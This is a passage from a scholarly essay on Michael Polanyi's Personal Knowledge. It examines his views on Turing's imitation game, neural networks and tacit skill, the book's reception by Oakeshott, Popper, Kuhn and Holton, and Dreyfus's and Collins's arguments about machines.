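In the imitation game of Turing's 1950 paper, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human being and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Polanyi dismisses the game in a footnote on page 263, which Blum quotes. The footnote says that Turing turned the question of whether machines can think into the experimental question of whether a machine could "deceive us as to its own nature" as successfully as a human being could. In the main text, Polanyi allows that a machine might simulate thinking and feeling well enough to deceive us altogether. But he holds that if two things are "known from the start to be different in their nature", no later experience could justify treating them as identical.

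Polanyi is right that a successful imitation need not be the real thing. Turing did not claim otherwise, since he offered the imitation game as a replacement for a question he found too vague to discuss. But Polanyi assumes what he had to prove when he uses the phrase "known from the start". Everyone knows that people and computers are made differently, and the dispute is over whether only people can think. Polanyi also rules out in advance any evidence that could change his mind, which is odd in a book about holding beliefs firmly while admitting that they may be false.

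The footnote also fits badly with Polanyi's own account of how people know each other. In Chicago, he said that we can know the responsible core of another person only by conversing with it, because no measurement reveals it. The questioner in Turing's game is also conversing. If conversation can reveal a mind, then a machine that converses well for long enough provides some evidence of the kind that Polanyi trusted most. He could answer that we must first accept the other speaker as a person, but then conversation is not how we find out whether the speaker is one.

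### Machines whose rules nobody wrote

Polanyi's claim that nobody can give a machine an unspecifiable skill meets its hardest test in artificial neural networks, which can learn from labeled cases as the doctor in his example did. A network consists of many simple units. Each multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up with a constant b, and applies a fixed function f:

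output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

To train a network to read X-rays, an engineer starts with arbitrary weights and gives it an image that an expert has labeled. The network computes an answer, and the training program measures its error, E. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how E would change with each weight, and the program shifts every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

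new w = w − η ∂E/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many repetitions with many images, the network can often classify X-rays it has never received before.

The engineer can print out every weight, so in one sense the network is fully specifiable. But nobody wrote the rule it uses to distinguish a tumor from a shadow, and no such rule is written in the printout. The engineer is like the person with an exact map of an unknown clock, who can predict everything it will do without knowing what the parts are for.

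Polanyi therefore has to give up either a claim about skills or a claim about machines. If the list of weights specifies the skill, then a skill he thought unspecifiable can be specified. If it does not, because nobody can learn from the list how to read an X-ray, then a machine can have an unspecifiable skill. If he denies that the network knows anything, unspecifiability is no longer what distinguishes the mind.

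Polanyi's evidence from animals has a similar weakness. He cited the psychologist Karl Lashley's rats, which still found their way through a maze after Lashley had cut the neural paths they used to learn it. One dragged itself along by its forepaws, and another rolled over at every turn. Polanyi contrasted the rats with machines, which he thought worked by fixed structures. But what a neural network has learned is usually spread over a great many weights, and the network often keeps working after an engineer removes some of them. The rats did something more impressive, since they improvised new movements, but surviving damage to a path does not show that an animal is more than a mechanism.

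Some of Polanyi's followers have accepted part of this. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, says that Polanyi underestimated early neural network theory and would now notice how closely networks resemble his account of skill. A network combines many inputs into one output, much as a person relies on many clues to grasp one meaning. Lowney also compares training a network with training a martial artist, who after months of trying to follow instructions may suddenly discover how to put hip power into a punch.

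Lowney keeps Polanyi's view that nobody can reduce such a skill to its parts. A network has hidden layers between input and output, and programmers cannot read off their functions directly. The concepts that describe what the whole network does don't quite fit the processing underneath, a mismatch that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky called a "dimension shift". A network can run on an ordinary digital computer, one step at a time, but Lowney does not think this reduces it to physics. The computer is also a machine, and nobody could tell from a complete physical description of a machine whether it was working or broken.

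Part of this resemblance is less significant than it looks. A circuit of a few transistors can output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing only one of them doesn't help you predict the output, yet engineers understand the circuit completely. Hidden layers are much harder to understand, but this may be because nobody has worked them out yet, as Turing said of the mind.

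Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, calls the recent advance of AI "a strong validation" of Polanyi's insights into how knowing happens. The advance does support Polanyi's view that people can use language and recognize patterns without following stated rules, but it counts against his view of what a machine can acquire.

Lowney distinguishes people from machines by what Polanyi called indwelling. A blind person who has learned to use a stick feels what its tip touches, as if the stick were part of the body. Lowney argues that a network can model this process but does not experience it, because it has no body through which the signs it handles could mean anything to it. This argument is easier to defend than Polanyi's claim about skills because a machine's success at a task does not refute it, but that also makes it hard to say what would refute it.

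Lowney thinks that consciousness might arise in different materials, just as birds and bees fly by different means, though the material may matter. This revises Polanyi's claim that no later experience could justify crediting a machine with a mind. Heder stresses Polanyi's confidence in openly held belief and the active involvement of the person who holds it, which fits the more open view. If accepting that someone knows something is a commitment, so is refusing to accept that a machine does, and whoever refuses may be wrong.

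## How philosophers and scientists received the book

The first reviewers of *Personal Knowledge* mostly liked Polanyi's account of science but complained about the writing. They disagreed most about whether he could base knowledge on personal commitment without making it subjective or a matter of trusting experts. His passages on computing machines drew little comment. When philosophers later cited him in arguments about artificial intelligence, they mostly used his account of skill.

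### The first reviews

The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott published a two-page review, *Books; The Human Coefficient*, in the September 1958 issue of *Encounter*. Mitchell, in *Michael Polanyi and Michael Oakeshott*, quotes his complaint that the book was "disordered, repetitive, digressive, and often obscure", a jungle through which the reader had to hack his way. But Oakeshott agreed with Polanyi that scientific knowing is a skill that people acquire by practice and cannot reduce to rules. Fennell thinks later readers have remembered the criticisms and overlooked how much Oakeshott approved of.

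Oakeshott's serious doubt was about subjectivism. He saw that Polanyi's theory avoids it only if human thought has an innate affinity for making contact with reality. He thought Polanyi had accepted this premise too easily, and suspected him of "philosophical innocence". The doubt is fair, because even if a scientist is sincere and responsible in claiming to have found something real, that gives nobody else a reason to think scientists are good at finding real things.

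Polanyi based this view on the success of science. Moore (1959), reviewing the book in *Philosophy of Science*, found this fairly persuasive. He predicted that a dedicated logical empiricist, who ties the meaning of scientific statements to what people can observe, would keep his views but hold them with less conviction. He ranked Polanyi below Charles Peirce and Alfred North Whitehead as a philosopher but above them as a scientist.

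Moore dwelt on Polanyi's story of the physicist D. C. Miller. In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found almost none. Miller repeated the experiment with better equipment and got a positive result, which contradicted relativity, yet physicists went on believing the theory. In 1955, Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalyzed Miller's data and traced the effect largely to differences in temperature. Physicists had therefore been right to disregard Miller's result long before anyone could explain it. The story supports Polanyi's claim that they relied on judgment, but it took the later reanalysis to show that their judgment was sound.

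Other reviewers were friendly but less exact. A short notice in the *Review of Metaphysics*, signed R. F. T., recommended the book as "required reading for epistemologists" but remarked that Polanyi could have built more theory on his examples. *Science and Spirit* (1960), a review article in *Philosophy*, begins by calling the lectures an important series and describes their purpose as an account of science, including its metaphysical presuppositions and the society in which it does best. Laurence Bright, a Dominican who reviewed Polanyi for *Blackfriars* in 1959, expected scientists to find the thesis paradoxical, since their work involves removing everything personal from their results before they publish. Bright admired Polanyi's thought but admitted that the book had disconcerted him and that he had based his summary largely on what he already knew of Polanyi.

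### Popper's attack

Karl Popper was much more hostile. He held that science advances when people propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. In his preface to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published a year after Polanyi's book, he warned against "an obscurantist faith in the expert's special skill" and in the expert's "personal knowledge and authority". He thought this faith suited a "post-critical" age that was proud of destroying rational thought. Popper did not name Polanyi, but the subtitle of *Personal Knowledge* was *Towards a Post-Critical Philosophy*, and Hosinski (1983) notes in *Process, Insight, and Empirical Method* that Popper later confirmed that he had meant Polanyi.

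Polanyi and Popper had known each other since 1932, when Popper was a schoolteacher in Vienna. At the suggestion of Polanyi's brother Karl, Popper sent Polanyi a long manuscript on the theory of knowledge. Jacobs and Mullins, in *Michael Polanyi and Karl Popper*, infer from the letters that Polanyi found it hard to read and that Popper then sent him a summary of two and a quarter pages. By the late 1940s they were meeting to discuss their work, and Polanyi told Popper that one of his essays would never have been written without him.

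Polanyi and Popper began to fall out over "The Stability of Beliefs", a paper that Polanyi read in London on 9 June 1952 to a group that Popper chaired. Polanyi later worked it into the book. The paper's main example came from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who had studied the Azande of central Africa. The Azande consulted an oracle by giving a fowl a ritually prepared poison and seeing whether it died. Evans-Pritchard thought the result depended on the dose, but he could not persuade them to test this.

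Polanyi gave three reasons why such a system survives contrary evidence. Believers answer each objection separately, using the rest of the system. They have a reserve of extra explanations for awkward cases, as ancient astronomers added epicycles, or small circles, to save their theory of the planets. And because they explain away each contrary case as it arises, such cases never accumulate into a rival theory. Polanyi argued that scientists protect their beliefs in the same ways. He still rejected Zande magic, but denied that any general principle of doubt had led him to reject it.

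Popper replied in a letter that Jacobs and Mullins published in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). He accepted that the parallel between Zande religion and science went far, but insisted that there were "structural differences" between them. He wrote that anyone can explain these differences away, and that faith in reason means refusing to do so. He thought that treating the two systems as alike in structure would lead to "relativism, or skepticism, or mysticism".

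But scientists do sometimes explain away contrary evidence, and are sometimes right to. Hosinski repeats an example from Polanyi's earlier writing. Chemists had arranged the elements by increasing atomic weight, but had to put argon (39.95) before potassium (39.10) to group each with elements that behaved like it. They kept the periodic table despite the contradiction. In 1913, Henry Moseley's work with X-rays showed that the order follows the charge of the nucleus, which is 18 for argon and 19 for potassium. Popper could say that explaining away contrary evidence is legitimate if it leads to new tests, as it eventually did here. However, the chemists had to decide whether to trust the table before they knew that, so they could not have used Popper's rule to decide.

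In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi objected to Popper's method on the grounds that a scientist risks defeat because he craves success, but never seeks defeat. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton, in *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science* (1992), thought this was obviously the view of a working scientist. Polanyi's description is probably true of most scientists, but Popper's method can still work, because a scientist often has rivals who would be glad to refute his theory.

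Polanyi suggested in a 1965 letter that the quarrel become a public debate, but it never did. In 1970 he told the psychologist Donald Campbell privately that Popper's writings on science seemed to him "just plain nonsense", and the next year he wrote to the president of the Royal Society to oppose Popper's election. The Society elected Popper in 1976, the year Polanyi died.

### What the defense leaves unanswered

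Polanyi answered the charge of subjectivism by appealing to universal intent. Grene defended him on this ground and complained that even admirers misread him. One biologist, for example, had celebrated Polanyi for showing that scientific knowledge is subjective. The philosopher Susan Haack (2019) also rejects that reading in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, which she wrote in 1980. She points out that for Polanyi, believing a theory does not make it true, and that the world can surprise people who believe it.

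Grene saw that the Azande remain a problem, because they too hold their beliefs with universal intent. In Part Four, Polanyi distinguishes a competent scientist's mistake within a true system from correct reasoning within a false one. He says the second has only "subjective validity" and gives the Azande as his example. Grene thought that Polanyi, having argued that nobody can prove the premises of modern science, was now using it to judge everyone else. "But where has historical contingency, where has fallibility gone?" she asked. She preferred to leave commitment precarious, and admitted that she did not know how to persuade people who rejected it.

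Haack likewise finds relativism in Polanyi's account of how people choose between worldviews. Polanyi had chosen the scientific one but thought no neutral argument would move someone committed to another. Haack weakens Popper's objection, though she does not answer it, by adding that Popper was in a similar position, since he believed that people must accept his critical rationalism by an ethical decision.

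Polanyi could have said more about the fowls. A Zande and an anthropologist can both see whether a bird dies. If the anthropologist can predict this better from the dose than the Zande can from the ritual, both can recognize that advantage. The Zande may still explain away every failure. But Popper was right that a system that predicts the next case differs from one that can only explain it afterwards.

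The charge of deference to experts is harder to answer. Polanyi did not want science to depend on a few great authorities. As Haack explains, he thought each scientist could judge only work close to his own, but that these areas overlap, so scientists together oversee the whole field. This protects science from one arrogant expert, but not from a mistake that most experts share. Polanyi himself had suffered from such a mistake. Holton recalls that when Polanyi presented an early theory at a meeting in Berlin that Einstein attended, his colleagues rejected it, and it took more than a decade to begin to gain acceptance. An outsider who trusted the experts during that time would have been wrong, and Polanyi does not explain how outsiders could notice such a mistake.

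### Kuhn and the historians

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, made one of Polanyi's themes famous. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists can share a paradigm, an accepted model of how to do research, without sharing a full set of rules. He credited Polanyi with the similar idea that much of a scientist's success depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot state explicitly.

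In a postscript of 1969, Kuhn explained how students acquire such knowledge from worked examples. They learn Newton's second law as F = ma, but each kind of problem needs its own version. For a body that has fallen a distance s, the law becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²,

and for a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical,

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt².

Kuhn specified what Polanyi's apprentice learns, namely which situations resemble each other. A student may know F = ma by heart and still be unable to write the equation for a particular problem. After enough exercises, the student begins to see a new problem as like one already solved.

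Polanyi complained to Campbell that Kuhn had largely repeated his ideas without reference to their origins. This was unfair, since Kuhn's book cited Polanyi. Popper suggested in 1982 that Kuhn had picked up "subjectivism and elitism" from Polanyi.

Holton tested Polanyi's claim that Einstein had reached relativity by "pure speculation", before he had heard of the Michelson–Morley experiment. Textbooks presented the theory as Einstein's response to that experiment. Polanyi had checked his claim by having N. Balazs, a physicist at Princeton, ask Einstein in the summer of 1953. Balazs reported that the experiment had played no part in founding the theory, although Einstein had read about it before he published.

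A secondhand report in a footnote did not convince historians. Holton spent most of a year on the question, and in 1969 he published a long article that largely supported Polanyi. But he found that Polanyi's phrase "pure speculation" went too far, because Einstein had relied on a thought experiment about traveling alongside a beam of light and on older experiments, including Faraday's.

Holton suggested that Polanyi's success might itself be experimental evidence for tacit knowledge, since Polanyi had reached roughly the right conclusion without serious study. This is generous, because Polanyi had Einstein's word, which is better evidence than a hunch. One correct hunch is also weak evidence without a count of the wrong ones, which Holton thought were more common than Polanyi fully admitted.

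### The passages on machines

Moore, Bright and R. F. T. discussed Polanyi's theory of knowledge without mentioning computing machines or Gödel's theorem. Bright's review mentions a machine only in describing the positivist view of a scientific theory as a machine for predicting facts. Polanyi had told Popper in 1950 that the problem of mind and machine had long occupied him, but his main discussion of it takes up about eight of the book's 428 pages. Turing and Newman, the people best placed to criticize it, had given their objections in 1949.

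In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus used Polanyi's example of the cyclist to attack the assumption that if a rule describes what a skilled person does, a computer can use the rule to do the same. He argued that Polanyi's rule relating the curve of a bicycle's path to its speed describes what the rider achieves but doesn't explain how. Unlike Polanyi, Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the cyclist follows the rule even unconsciously.

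Dreyfus's argument is stronger than Polanyi's against programmers who tried to extract rules from experts. Patient questioning might uncover hidden rules, but not if experts follow none. The argument does not show, however, that a machine must ride a bicycle as a person does. Engineers did not need to know what happens in a cyclist's head to build robots that balance on bicycles.

The sociologist Harry Collins accepted this and openly disagreed with Polanyi. Lowney explains that Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what an expert passes on to apprentices without spelling it out, although further inquiry could make it explicit. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as in cycling, and Collins thinks science could in principle explain it and a machine could have it. Collective tacit knowledge is what people absorb by living in a society, such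 as knowing when a move in a martial art counts as fair. Collins believes nobody can yet reduce this to instructions for a machine.

To show that cycling is only somatic, Collins imagined doing it where gravity is so weak that a bicycle topples very slowly. A little mechanics shows why this matters. If nobody steers, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a time

t = √(h / g),

where h is the height of the rider's center of gravity and g the acceleration of gravity. With h at 1 meter, this takes about 0.32 seconds on earth, which is too quick for anyone to consult a rule. If gravity were 10,000 times weaker, it would take 32 seconds, and a beginner could read the instructions between corrections. So Polanyi's beginner fails because he is slow, which is no obstacle to a machine.

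Lowney's point about hidden layers is a reasonable reply to Collins, because a machine can succeed at a task without making the skill explicit.

Lowney also attributes to both Dreyfus and Collins the claim that computers would never drive cars. He says Dreyfus's reason was that driving depends on skills nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. Lowney's text is missing the note that should identify the passage in Dreyfus, so it is unclear where Dreyfus said this or how firmly. For Collins, Lowney cites two pages of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), where Collins contrasts balancing a bicycle with riding it in traffic, which demands social knowledge such as how to make eye contact with drivers at a junction. Lowney takes Collins to mean that no computer could have this knowledge.

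If Dreyfus and Collins did say "never" about self-driving cars, they were wrong. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later extended it to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Lowney, writing in 2026, treats self-driving cars as an established fact. But when he asks whether Dreyfus and Collins were mistaken, he answers "Not really", because he thinks they had identified important skills.

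The success of self-driving cars counts more against Collins than against Dreyfus. The cars rely heavily on neural networks trained on examples, so their success does not show that anyone could have written down a driver's skill as explicit rules. Collins's claim concerned social knowledge, and the cars now take turns at junctions and give way to pedestrians. He could reply that Waymo limits its cars to areas it has prepared, and that they can request guidance from its staff in unclear situations. He could also say that the cars only copy conventions that people made, though a learner driver does the same.
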